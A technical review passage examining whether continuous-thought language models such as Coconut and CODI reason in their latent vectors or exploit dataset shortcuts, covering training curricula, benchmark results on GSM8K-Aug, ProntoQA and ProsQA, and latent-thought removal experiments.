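# Do continuous-thought models reason, or do they exploit shortcuts?

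## How continuous-thought models work and what gains were reported

Continuous-thought models are language models that do part of their intermediate work in hidden vectors instead of written words. An ordinary language model that solves a problem step by step writes out each step before the answer, which is called explicit chain of thought (CoT). A continuous-thought model uses a short sequence of vectors instead of this text. It feeds each vector back to itself as its next input, and after a fixed number of them it writes the answer. Names for these vectors include latent thoughts, latent tokens and continuous thoughts.

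Continuous-thought models are attractive partly because producing a handful of vectors takes less time than writing several sentences. Another motivation is the conjecture that words are a poor medium for reasoning, because most of the words in a written solution are there to make it readable. Since late 2024, several research groups have reported that continuous-thought models come close to written reasoning on some benchmarks and beat it on others.

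Researchers dispute whether the latent thoughts do the reasoning. A model might reach the right answer through a shortcut, a regularity in the dataset that makes the intended inference unnecessary. Its improvement might also come from its training rather than from the vectors it produces at test time. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how the model works, how its developers trained it, and which baselines they compared it with.

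### From written tokens to latent thoughts

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, works on tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It begins by looking up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019 on which most of the experiments in this field rest, an embedding is a list of 768 numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and in every layer each position can take in information from the positions before it (attention). The vector that leaves the top of the stack is the hidden state. An output matrix turns the last hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the decoding procedure picks a token. That token joins the text and the cycle starts again. In symbols:

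$$h_t = F\big(e(x_1), \dots, e(x_t)\big), \qquad p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far, $e(x)$ is the embedding of a token, $F$ is the stack of layers, $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, and $W$ is the output matrix.

Written reasoning uses this cycle to gain depth that a single pass doesn't have. A result that has reached the top of the stack becomes a token, which re-enters at the bottom so the network can run it through all of its layers again. However, the token's identity is the only information from $h_t$ that returns to the bottom of the stack.

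Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took the word out of the loop. Their method, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), switches between a language mode and a latent mode. A marker straight after the question opens the latent mode, and a second marker closes it. If the opening marker stands at position $i$, then for the latent positions after it

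$$h_t = F\big(e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\, h_i,\, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\big).$$

The model uses its last layer's hidden state at one position as the input at the next, without choosing a token in between. The first latent thought is the hidden state at the opening marker, by which point the network has processed the whole question. After the closing marker, the model writes ordinary text again. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that decided when to stop, found that a fixed number of latent thoughts worked about as well, and used six on every dataset. The model therefore makes seven sequential passes through its layers before the answer begins.

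They also suggest that because a vector doesn't have to represent a single word, it can hold several possible next steps at once, somewhat like a breadth-first search.

The loop lets the model compute in sequential steps but doesn't force it to. When the model writes its answer, it can attend to both the latent thoughts and every word of the question, so the architecture allows it to work out the answer from the question alone. Whether it uses the latent thoughts depends on training.

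### The staged curriculum

Hao and colleagues start with written solutions and gradually replace the written steps with latent thoughts, because latent thoughts have no known correct values to train toward. They adapted this schedule from earlier work on "internalising" written reasoning. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ latent thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps, where $c$ is the number of latent thoughts per step. They set $c$ to two for arithmetic and one for the logic datasets.

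*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) discusses a three-step arithmetic problem that can illustrate the schedule. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long did she play? The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70.

In the first stage, the model trains on the question, all three equations and the answer, as any model with written reasoning would. Training reduces the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to each correct token.

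In stage one, two latent thoughts replace the first equation. The loss now covers only the remaining text, which is 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, and the answer. The first of these doesn't depend on the removed equation, but the second uses its result, 30, which no longer appears in the text. Training rewards the model for having that 30 available, whether a latent thought carries it or the model recomputes it from the question when needed.

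In stage two, there are four latent thoughts, and only 30 + 40 = 70 and the answer are still written out. The model must now get both products without writing the multiplications. In stage three, there are six latent thoughts between the question and the answer, and no written steps.

For longer problems, the arithmetic schedule has an extra stage that removes any remaining text steps and keeps the number of latent thoughts at six. In one example from the Coconut paper, a man pays $100 to cut his grass each time it grows from 2 inches to 4, at half an inch a month. The solution takes four equations, so the last (100 × 3 = 300) is still written out after stage three. The logic datasets, whose solutions have at most six steps, use six stages after the initial one.

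No term in the loss compares a latent thought with the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues stress this as an advantage, writing that the objective pushes a latent thought only to help predict what follows, not to compress the deleted sentence, so the model is free to find something better than the human wording. That freedom also means the latent thoughts may contain nothing useful. Training also takes longer than usual, because six latent thoughts require seven forward passes that must run one after another.

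### CODI and the methods with direct supervision

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept the feedback loop and dropped the stages. They argue that a curriculum invites forgetting: if the model fails to form a good latent thought at one stage, the error carries over into the next. CODI relies on self-distillation, in which a single network plays both teacher and student. As teacher it trains on the question, the written reasoning and the answer. As student it sees the question, produces six latent thoughts and writes the answer. The training loss is a weighted sum of three parts. The first two are ordinary prediction losses for the two roles. The third compares teacher and student at one token only, the colon in "The answer is:", and penalises the distance $D$ between their activations there:

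$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|\,\mathrm{sg}[t_l] - s_l\,\big|$$

Here $t_l$ and $s_l$ are the activations of teacher and student in layer $l$, and $M$ is the number of layers. The stop-gradient operator sg blocks gradients through the teacher's activations, so this term pulls the student toward the teacher and not the reverse. Shen and colleagues justify the choice of a single token with an approximate derivation that leaves out the softmax in attention. The derivation implies that written reasoning roughly adds a shift to this token's activation, which the student can learn to reproduce.

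Two ablations (tests that remove or alter one component) show how much accuracy depends on this third term. Without it, GPT-2's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic falls from 43.7% to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% of a model trained on questions and answers alone. Accuracy also falls, to 31.7%, if the teacher's written reasoning includes the last step. That step contains the answer, so the teacher can copy it, and the teacher's activation at the colon then contains little information about the earlier steps. CODI's training data therefore leave out the last step. At test time, CODI differs from Coconut only in that a small two-layer network transforms each hidden state before it goes back into the model.

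The distillation term influences the latent thoughts only through their effect on the colon. Later methods supervise the latent thoughts directly. SIM-CoT (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second decoder, used only during training, that must reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent thought. CoLaR (Tan, Li and colleagues, *Think Silently, Think Fast*, 2025) trains a dedicated output head to predict compressed embeddings, each of which merges several consecutive tokens of the written reasoning, and then applies reinforcement learning. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised and SIM-CoT and CoLaR as strongly supervised.

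### The three datasets

GSM8K-Aug is a version of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, with the training set expanded to about 385,000 problems using GPT-4. Each step in its solutions is an equation with no prose. The Carmen problem is a typical example. The model has to produce a number as its answer, so guessing rarely works. The test set is the original 1,319 problems from GSM8K, so many papers report the results simply as "GSM8K".

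ProntoQA tests deduction over invented categories. In one problem, the model is given 25 statements and must decide whether "Stella is not floral" is true or false. Six of the statements form a chain: Stella is a zumpus, zumpuses are gorpuses, gorpuses are rompuses, rompuses are yumpuses, yumpuses are lorpuses, and lorpuses are floral. The answer is therefore "False". The other 19 statements are distractors. Guessing scores about 50% because there are two possible answers. There are 9,000 training problems and 800 test problems.

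Hao and colleagues built the third dataset, ProsQA, to require more search. Each problem is based on a directed graph with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links, and the text states every link as a sentence. The question offers two categories, as in "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The answer here is lempus, because Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. Only one of the two categories can be reached from the named individual. The shortest correct path has 3.8 links on average, and many other paths from the start never reach the target. The model answers in a full sentence ("Tom is a lempus."). Cui and colleagues put the chance level at about 50% here too. ProsQA has 17,886 training problems and 500 test problems, so each test question changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

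### The reported accuracies

The main comparison in the Coconut paper is between Coconut and two baselines, all starting from the same GPT-2 model. The explicit chain-of-thought (CoT) baseline is trained on written reasoning steps and writes out its own steps at test time. The no-CoT baseline is trained only on questions and answers, and it answers immediately.

Two groups have since repeated these experiments. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reran the written-reasoning and Coconut models under the original settings. Dilgren and Wiegreffe retrained all of the models with the developers' published code and extended CODI to the two logic datasets. For CODI on arithmetic they tested the checkpoint that Shen and colleagues had released. Accuracies are in percent, all for GPT-2:

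| Model | Reported by | GSM8K-Aug | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | Hao and colleagues | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 42.0 | 100.0 | 77.7 |
| | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 41.6 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
| No-CoT | Hao and colleagues | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 16.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| Coconut | Hao and colleagues | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 34.2 | 99.9 | 96.3 |
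| | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 33.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| CODI | Shen and colleagues | 43.7 | – | – |
| | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |

Coconut's published scores are reliable. Both replications came within about one point of them on every dataset, and both were done by researchers who doubt that the latent thoughts do what their inventors suppose. Their agreement confirms that the results repeat, but it is weaker evidence that a fresh implementation would give the same values, because both groups stayed close to the original training procedure. Wei and colleagues report a somewhat higher arithmetic score for Coconut (36.6%), which rises to 44.8% when they add their own supervision. Their no-CoT figures match those of Shen and colleagues to the decimal on four benchmarks, so they probably reused those figures instead of rerunning the baseline.

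Coconut is also clearly faster than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues measured 0.09 seconds per problem with Coconut and 0.26 with written reasoning on arithmetic, and 0.11 and 0.85 seconds on ProntoQA.

### Which gains need explaining

On GSM8K-Aug, Coconut beats only the no-CoT baseline, doubling that baseline's accuracy but falling almost nine points short of written reasoning. Shen and colleagues report that CODI nearly matches their own written-reasoning model on GPT-2, with 43.7% against 44.1%. On the larger Llama-3.2-1B, CODI reaches 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning. Coconut's lead over no-CoT also narrows in larger models. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut scored 31.7% against 26.0% for no-CoT with Llama 3.2-3B, and 43.6% against 42.2% with Llama 3-8B. These runs used fewer epochs and one latent thought per step instead of two, so model size may not be the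 only cause. Hao and colleagues suspect that long pre-training on text makes the switch to latent reasoning harder.

Coconut scores 17.6 points higher than the no-CoT model, but the two models differ in two ways. Coconut uses latent thoughts at test time, and it was also trained on hundreds of thousands of written solutions that were not in the no-CoT model's training data. This comparison alone cannot show which difference produced the gain. Hao and colleagues also trained variants that keep the curriculum but have no latent thoughts, and these come close to Coconut on the two logic datasets.

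ProntoQA leaves little room for improvement because a model that answers immediately already gets 93.8% right, or 87.9% in the replication by Dilgren and Wiegreffe. Coconut beats written reasoning by one percentage point, which is about the published margin of error, and written reasoning scores slightly higher in both replications.

ProsQA is the only one of the three datasets on which Coconut clearly beats written reasoning. The gap is 19.5 points in the original paper, 18.6 in the rerun by Zhang and colleagues and 23.8 in the one by Dilgren and Wiegreffe. That is too large to be noise, even with 500 test questions, but it reflects the written-reasoning model's weakness as much as Coconut's strength. GPT-2 with written steps scores 77.5%, less than one point above GPT-2 without them, and in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication it scores slightly lower. A model would score about 77% if it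 solved a little over half of the problems and guessed between two answers on the rest. Hao and colleagues found that the written chains often cite links that the problem doesn't contain, or follow valid links to a category that the question didn't ask about.

Larger models make fewer of these mistakes. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained four models on ProsQA with both written reasoning and Coconut. GPT-2 scored 85.3% with written reasoning and 99.0% with Coconut. SmolLM2-1.7B, which has roughly fourteen times as many parameters, scored 98.3% and 100.0%. So Coconut's advantage over written reasoning seems to come from small models' difficulty in writing out a search, and it may well disappear with scale. Its advantage over the no-CoT baseline, some twenty points on GPT-2, still needs an explanation.

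CODI runs the same loop as Coconut at test time, with the same number of latent thoughts, except that a small network transforms each hidden state. It beats Coconut by about nine points on arithmetic but reaches only 81.6% on ProsQA, about sixteen points below Coconut and less than six above a model that answers immediately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not report any special tuning of CODI for logic problems, and better settings might raise its score. Even so, each method does better on one of the two datasets although their loops are nearly identical, so the loop alone probably doesn't explain Coconut's 97% on ProsQA. Much of that score must come from the training, or from something in ProsQA that the model picks up during training.

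## What the shortcut explanation claims, and what the three datasets give away

Coconut beats the no-CoT baseline on ProsQA by about twenty points, possibly because it learned to get the answer from a regularity in the dataset. Cui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both defend versions of this explanation. Because it is about what the model computes, it goes further than the findings, often presented with it, that a model does not need its latent thoughts and that its gain comes from its training. Both findings could be true of a model that reasons correctly about every problem.

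### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a regularity of the dataset that predicts the answer without the inference that the task exists to test. To make this exact, let $T(x)$ be the right answer to question $x$ under the rules of the task, and let $g(x)$ be the answer that some procedure gives. In ProsQA, $T(x)$ is whichever option a chain of statements connects to the named individual. The procedure $g$ relies on a shortcut if

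$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[g(x) = T(x)\big] \gg \text{chance} \qquad \text{but} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D'}\big[g(x) = T(x)\big] \lesssim \text{chance}.$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, and $D'$ is a set of equally well-formed problems in which the regularity is missing or reversed. The problems in $D'$ must use the same kinds of statements and take no more steps than those in $D$. Otherwise, sound procedures would also count as shortcuts, since any fixed network fails once a problem is long enough.

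A model can take a shorter route to the answer without using a shortcut in this sense. In one arithmetic problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe print, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. The written solution goes from 60 yogurts to 15 packs of four to $75. A model could instead work out that Terry spends $2.50 a day and multiply by 30. This method skips the intended steps but would give the right answer whatever the numbers were.

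Another of their examples shows what a real shortcut in arithmetic might look like. A company has 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion and 10% a bonus, and the task is to find how many got neither. The dataset's answer is 360, which is right only if nobody got both. A model could learn from such problems to subtract both groups every time. In a version where everyone with a bonus had also been promoted, the right answer would be 420, but a model with this habit would still answer 360.

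The definition is easier to apply to logic than to arithmetic. Hao and colleagues report an average of 1.6 shortest paths per ProsQA problem, so the intended inference is fairly clear. For arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used an extended dataset that lists one to ten valid solutions per problem, with a median of five. A model that departs from the written solution may be following another valid one.

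### Four accounts of a correct answer

Suppose a continuous-thought model correctly answers that Carmen spent 70 minutes on her puzzles. It may have used stepwise inference in its latent thoughts. One latent thought would encode 30, the minutes for the crosswords, a later one would encode 40, and the model would add the two when it writes the answer. This is roughly what Hao and colleagues mean by "chaining" continuous thoughts.

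The model may instead have worked out the answer through single-pass computation, inside its layers as it read the question, without using the latent thoughts. GPT-2 has twelve layers, and each can build on the output of the one below, so a single pass has room for several dependent steps. The computation is sound if it takes account of everything the answer depends on. Such a model reasons, but not in the latent thoughts, where its developers intended it to. Hao and colleagues leave room for this possibility when they suggest that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic datasets, since variants without latent thoughts also do well there.

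A dataset shortcut would usually also be a single-pass computation, but an unsound one. The model would answer based on a cue in the question, such as how often a category occurs.

The remaining account attributes the gain to the training schedule. Coconut trains, in a particular order, on written solutions that the no-CoT baseline never sees. It may also train for longer. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 experiments, Coconut went through the data 50 times and the two baselines 25 times. This account explains where the ability came from but not what the model learned, which could be a sound single-pass computation or a shortcut.

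The four accounts predict different results for the existing experiments. One experiment replaces the latent thoughts with pause tokens, which are learned filler tokens that give the model extra positions to compute in but carry no result from one step to the next. The predictions in the table apply when a single account holds for the whole dataset.

| Account | Latent thoughts removed | Latent thoughts corrupted or swapped | Pause tokens with the same curriculum | Unfamiliar problems |
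|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inference in latent thoughts | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls, and swapped-in content changes the answer | Accuracy stays below the latent model's | Accuracy survives when cues are missing or reversed; it falls when a problem needs more steps than the latent thoughts can carry |
| Sound single-pass computation | Little change | Little change | About the same accuracy | Accuracy survives when cues are missing or reversed; it falls when a problem needs more steps than the layers can carry out |
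| Dataset shortcut | Little change, if the model reads the cue from the question | Little change, on the same condition | About the same accuracy | Accuracy falls to chance when the cue is missing and below chance when it is reversed; longer problems do little harm if they keep the cue |
| Gain from the training schedule | Little change | Little change | About the same accuracy; latent thoughts without the curriculum bring no gain | No prediction, since it depends on what the schedule taught |

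Removing the latent thoughts, corrupting them or replacing them with pause tokens can provide evidence against stepwise inference in those thoughts, but none of these tests can distinguish a sound single-pass computation from a shortcut. That requires unfamiliar problems in which the shortcut's cue no longer predicts the answer. Testing on longer chains is inconclusive, because a sound procedure may also fail if it exceeds the model's capacity.

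Both accounts may be partly true of a real model. It could answer easy arithmetic problems in a single pass and need its latent thoughts for harder ones. It would then lose part of its accuracy if those thoughts were removed.

### The argument and its two gaps

The case for shortcuts usually runs as follows:

1. The model's answer does not depend on its latent thoughts.
2. Therefore the model does not infer the answer step by step.
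3. Therefore a regularity of the dataset produces the answer.

Zhang and colleagues state two hypotheses. If latent thoughts encode the model's reasoning, then targeted changes to them should change its output. If the model mainly exploits shortcuts, then it should fail on problems from outside its training distribution or on problems designed to mislead it. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of the models they tested on ProsQA have found a shortcut, because these models lose almost no accuracy without latent thoughts.

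The evidence for the opening premise is much stronger on the logic datasets than on arithmetic. Even where the premise holds, a model that can answer correctly without latent thoughts might still use them when they are available. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their models may perform some kind of search when the latent thoughts are not cut short, or while reading the prompt.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a model can infer Carmen's 70 minutes in several dependent steps across its layers without storing any of them in a latent thought. Zhang and colleagues nearly reach this conclusion when they suggest that the base model probably does the reasoning directly. If so, their steering results show where the reasoning happens but not how good it is.

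The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. An answer that doesn't come from visible stages may still come from a sound computation, such as a valid formula that the model applies at once. To establish a shortcut, researchers have to name a cue and show that the model's answers follow it when it conflicts with the logic. Cui and colleagues give a reason to expect shortcuts on ProsQA, which is that its logic is simpler and its patterns more repetitive than those of arithmetic problems. This makes a shortcut plausible but doesn't identify one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever features reduce the loss fastest, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that they did not investigate the causes in depth and that their analysis "remains largely speculative".

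Zhang and colleagues propose that latent thoughts capture and amplify shortcut signals, but also that the model barely depends on latent thoughts. These claims are in tension, because if the model relied on its latent thoughts for the shortcut, disturbing them should change its answers. The steering results fit better with a model that takes its cues, or reasons, directly from the question.

A drop in accuracy when latent thoughts are removed does not rule out a shortcut either. A model might use a shortcut to decide, for instance, that one of the two options is false, and store that verdict in a latent thought. Removing the thought would then lower accuracy even though the model had not made a proper inference. Dependence on latent thoughts is therefore necessary but not sufficient for stepwise latent inference.

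Papers in this field often conflate these claims. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, a 2026 causal study of latent reasoning, does so in its account of earlier work on arithmetic. It lists four papers that raise the possibility of shortcuts or task-specific heuristics, including Dilgren and Wiegreffe's. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that on arithmetic the models probably do compute intermediate steps. Their main objection concerns the logic datasets, where they attribute the gains to training.

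### Regularities in GSM8K-Aug

Shortcuts are least obvious in the arithmetic dataset. The answer is a number, so a cue that rules out one candidate helps little. The training problems are machine-made variants, so they probably repeat story patterns, and a model could learn which phrases tend to go with which operations. But the test set consists of the original GSM8K problems, so a shortcut learned from the variants helps only if it also works on the originals.

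The shortness of the solutions matters more, because a model may be able to work out many of the shorter ones in a single pass. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that solutions are one to eight equations long, and Hao and colleagues treat those with more than three as the long tail of the distribution. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, Llama-3.2-1B solves 30.1% of the test problems when trained to answer immediately.

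Cui and colleagues found that CODI on the same Llama model still scores around 30% without latent thoughts, about the same as that baseline, in which the model has never had them. They count the remaining accuracy as a sign of shortcut behaviour, but it shows only that the model can answer some problems directly. Those direct answers could rest on correct arithmetic or on habits like subtracting both groups of employees.

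### Regularities in ProntoQA

ProntoQA is more vulnerable to shortcuts because it has only two possible answers, so even a weak cue raises a model's score. Every problem also takes six steps, so a model can specialise in chains of exactly that length. Doing so would not be a shortcut by the definition above, because the model could still follow every link correctly. But it might fail on a chain of seven, and that failure would look much like a shortcut's.

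Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed a regularity in ProntoQA that does qualify as a shortcut. One can find the relevant chain by always moving to the category that belongs to the most other categories. They report that this rule solves every problem in the dataset.

The rule works on the Stella problem, where the question is whether Stella is floral. Stella is both a brimpus and a zumpus. Brimpuses belong to one further category and zumpuses to two, so the rule correctly selects zumpus. At each of the next four forks, the category on the correct path belongs to two further categories and its rival to none. Following the rule therefore leads from zumpus to gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus, and lorpuses are floral. These counts are logically irrelevant, since a few extra statements about brimpuses would make the rule select the wrong branch without changing the answer.

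A model can exploit this without counting links. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the category that belongs to the most other categories is also the one the prompt mentions most often, so a model can choose between categories at each fork by counting how often each is mentioned.

An even simpler cue, how often each category occurs, works on the Stella problem. Two of its 25 statements are about being floral: lorpuses are floral, and dumpuses are not. Lorpuses, the relevant category, occur in four statements, and dumpuses occur in one. The same cue works on the problem that Dilgren and Wiegreffe print, where the question is whether Max is not wooden. Numpuses, which are not wooden, occur in four statements, and yumpuses, which are wooden, occur in one. A model that chose the more frequent category would get both problems right without following any links, though two examples prove little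 about 9,000 problems.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that models could exploit their rule, but do not claim that any model does. The no-CoT baseline's accuracy of around 90% on ProntoQA would fit either a model that exploits such a rule or a network that has learned to follow six links in its layers.

### How ProsQA builds its problems

Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA with shortcuts in mind and published the procedure that generates it. The procedure starts with two unconnected nodes. One becomes the individual in the question, and the other, which we can call the decoy, becomes a different named individual. The procedure then adds nodes one at a time, linking each to existing nodes, which become its parents.

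For each new node, the procedure draws the number of parents from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. About 22% of these draws are zero, and a node without parents becomes another named individual. The procedure favours deep nodes as parents, which makes long chains more likely. It gives each candidate a weight of 1 plus 1.5 times its depth, so a node three links down has a weight of 5.5 and a node at the top has a weight of 1.

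The procedure also keeps the families of the two starting nodes partly separate. Each new node has a 35% chance of being barred from descending from the decoy, a 35% chance of being barred from descending from the individual in the question, and a 30% chance of being allowed any parent. Hao and colleagues explain that this balances the sizes of the families "to prevent model shortcuts".

Finally, the procedure chooses the two options, both of which are leaves (categories with no outgoing links). The correct option descends from the individual in the question but not from the decoy, and the false option descends from the decoy but not from the individual. Their order in the question is random, so favoring the first option doesn't improve accuracy.

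This design rules out some crude cues but leaves another regularity. The false option always descends from one particular other individual, the decoy, and the correct option never does. An option that descends from the decoy is therefore always false in ProsQA, even though two individuals can logically belong to the same category. A model that exploited this regularity would still have to trace a chain from the option back to the decoy, so it would save work only when that chain is short.

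That may happen often. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, ProsQA problems take three to six steps, so the correct option is always at least three links from the individual in the question. The published procedure does not ensure that the false option is equally far from the decoy.

### A worked example: is Eva a boompus or a gerpus?

Cui and colleagues print a ProsQA problem with 16 statements that asks whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. The shortest proof takes four links:

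Eva → zumpus → jompus → terpus → gerpus

The false option, boompus, appears in only two statements. One links it directly to another individual, Tom, and the other links it to storpus, a category Tom also belongs to. Tom must be the decoy, since he is the only individual whose links lead to boompus.

A model could rule out boompus just from the statement that Tom is a boompus, using the shortcut that a category linked directly to the wrong individual is probably the wrong option. It could also choose gerpus by preferring the option with fewer incoming links, since two links lead into boompus and only one leads into gerpus.

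Neither cue is logically valid. Suppose we swap the last words of two statements, so that every terpus is a boompus and every storpus is a gerpus. The chain from Eva still has four links but now ends at boompus, which is therefore the correct answer. Tom is still a boompus, and boompus still has two incoming links against one for gerpus, so both cues still favour gerpus. ProsQA's generator could not pair these two options, because boompus now descends from both Eva and Tom. Training on ProsQA would therefore never include this problem and would not correct a model's reliance on the cues.

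We can also eliminate boompus by sound reasoning. Three statements are enough to find everything above it, which is only storpus and Tom. Eva isn't among them, so we can't show that Eva is a boompus, and since one of the options must be right, the answer is gerpus. If we swap the last words of the two statements, this procedure gives the new correct answer. It needs barely more information than the shortcut, and on the original problem we can't tell from outside the model which of the two it used.

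Cui and colleagues use the problem to show which tokens Coconut attends to. The model writes "gerpus" as three tokens. For each one, they list the ten most attended tokens, leaving out the top one, which serves as a default target. All the listed tokens are in the question, not among the latent thoughts. In an arithmetic example, by contrast, most of the strongly attended tokens are latent thoughts.

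This is consistent with a shortcut, but equally consistent with a sound single-pass computation, since both work from the question. The two examples also differ in whether the model can copy the answer from the question. The word "gerpus" appears in its question, but the arithmetic answer, 18, does not, so copying may explain some of the contrast.

Other ProsQA problems can't be solved with these cues. In the one that Hao and colleagues print, which asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, no individual is directly next to either option and each option has exactly one incoming link, so neither cue distinguishes them. Tracing scrompus back to everything above it takes six statements, while the direct proof that Tom is a lempus takes three. The neighbouring-individual cue can even mislead within ProsQA, because the generator may place an unrelated individual directly above the correct option.

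### Could such cues account for the scores?

Suppose that a cue is present in a share $c$ of the problems and is right there with probability $r$, and that the model guesses between the two options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$A = c\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c).$$

Even a cue that is always right would have to be present in 94% of ProsQA problems to explain Coconut's 97% accuracy, so a cue that is only somewhat reliable is not enough. A much weaker cue, present in every problem but right only about three times in four, could explain the no-CoT baseline's 76.7%. Several weak cues together could achieve more than one alone, so this calculation doesn't rule out a shortcut for Coconut, but it does suggest that simple local cues explain the baseline better than they explain Coconut.

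The curriculum supports the same conclusion. In the Eva problem, once the curriculum has removed two written steps, the next sentence Coconut must predict is "Every jompus is a terpus." To predict it, the model has to know that the chain from Eva has reached jompus. Noticing that Tom is a boompus doesn't help. The middle stages therefore reward following the chain, whether the model does so in its latent thoughts or in its layers. The no-CoT baseline lacks this training signal because it learns only which of two options is correct for each problem.

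This pressure ends before training does. Once all written steps are gone, training scores only the answer, and Coconut spends the last 20 of its 50 epochs on ProsQA in that final stage. It could drift toward simpler cues during that time. Cui and colleagues observed a related loss of skill on arithmetic. When they gave Coconut fewer latent thoughts than usual, it often skipped the remaining steps, which earlier stages had taught it to write out, and jumped to the answer. They suspect that the later stages had overwritten the earlier skill.

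### Do trained models use these regularities?

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) identifies a regularity in this kind of data and tests whether models follow it. Using ProsQA's graph generator, it reports that correct options tend to have fewer incoming links than false ones, as in the Eva problem. The generator treats its two starting nodes alike when it grows the graph, so the imbalance probably arises when it selects the options. A category with many incoming links can be reached by many routes, and one of them is likely to be short. Requiring the correct option to lie at least three links away would therefore tend to exclude such categories.

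The study also finds that, among the categories the individual directly belongs to, those that lead to the correct option tend to have fewer incoming links and more outgoing ones. In the problem about Tom and the lempus, Tom is a terpus and a dumpus. Four links lead out of terpus, which is on the correct path, and none lead out of dumpus. A model could use this cue to choose where to start the chain, but the cue doesn't by itself identify the correct option.

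The study tests whether models rely on such features by using matched pairs of problems that isolate one feature at a time. The number of links into the options strongly affects the accuracy of models that answer directly and of models with pause tokens, at every reasoning depth tested. It has much less effect on models with latent thoughts and hardly any on models that write out their reasoning. The latent models are also less sensitive to the features around the start of the chain.

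These results support part of the shortcut explanation by showing that the generator leaves usable cues and that some models use them. But the models without latent thoughts depend on the cues most, whereas the explanation could account for Coconut's advantage only if latent models depended on them more. The comparison doesn't transfer directly to Coconut, because the latent models in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* learned without written steps. No published study appears to have run the same test on Coconut or CODI as their developers trained them, or to have identified a regularity that produces their answers on the three standard datasets.

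## Do the answers survive when latent thoughts are removed?

The case for shortcuts starts from the premise that the model's answer does not depend on its latent thoughts. Four studies have tested this directly by removing the latent thoughts from Coconut, CODI or both. The answers hardly change on the logic datasets. On arithmetic, most models lose accuracy, though by very different amounts, and one improves.

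### How the test works

In early stopping, the experimenter inserts the marker that closes the latent mode before the model has produced all six latent thoughts. In the extreme case, full removal, the closing marker immediately follows the opening one. The model's weights stay the same.

After the closing marker, Coconut could either answer or continue with written steps, as it learned to do in the middle stages of its curriculum. Dilgren and Wiegreffe force it to give a final answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compare the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two options in a ProsQA question and count the more likely option as its answer, so the model writes nothing. Without these precautions, a model that has lost its latent thoughts could still reason step by step in text.

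Hao and colleagues' evidence that Coconut performs a search on ProsQA came from runs in which it switched to written reasoning after a few latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reply that the curriculum trained the model on exactly this kind of mixed solution. The model can therefore be expected to continue one, and this doesn't show that it needs the steps to reach the answer.

Accuracy alone can hide changes, since a model may lose some right answers and gain others. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore compare each shortened run with the model's own answer after six latent thoughts, whether or not that answer is right. If $a_k$ is the answer after $k$ latent thoughts, their two measures are

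$$k_{\text{first}} = \min\{k : a_k = a_6\}, \qquad k_{\text{stable}} = \min\{k : a_j = a_6 \text{ for all } j \ge k\}.$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Carmen's puzzles with 40, 30, 70, 30, 70, 70 and 70 as the number of latent thoughts rises from zero to six. The first match comes at two latent thoughts, or 33% of the full six. The stable match comes at four, or 67%, because the answer returns to 30 at three.

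### On the logic datasets almost nothing changes

On ProsQA, both measures are 0.0% for Coconut on GPT-2. The model gave the same answer with no latent thoughts as with six on every problem, including the ones it got wrong. CODI on GPT-2 first reaches its final answer after 2.5% of its latent thoughts and keeps that answer from 4.0% onward. The latent-thought figures are all below 1% for GPT-2 on ProntoQA and for Llama-3.2-1B on both logic datasets. By contrast, GPT-2 with written reasoning first reaches its final answer after 92% of its steps on ProsQA. On ProntoQA it does so after only 46%, so models that reason in words can also reach their answer well before they finish.

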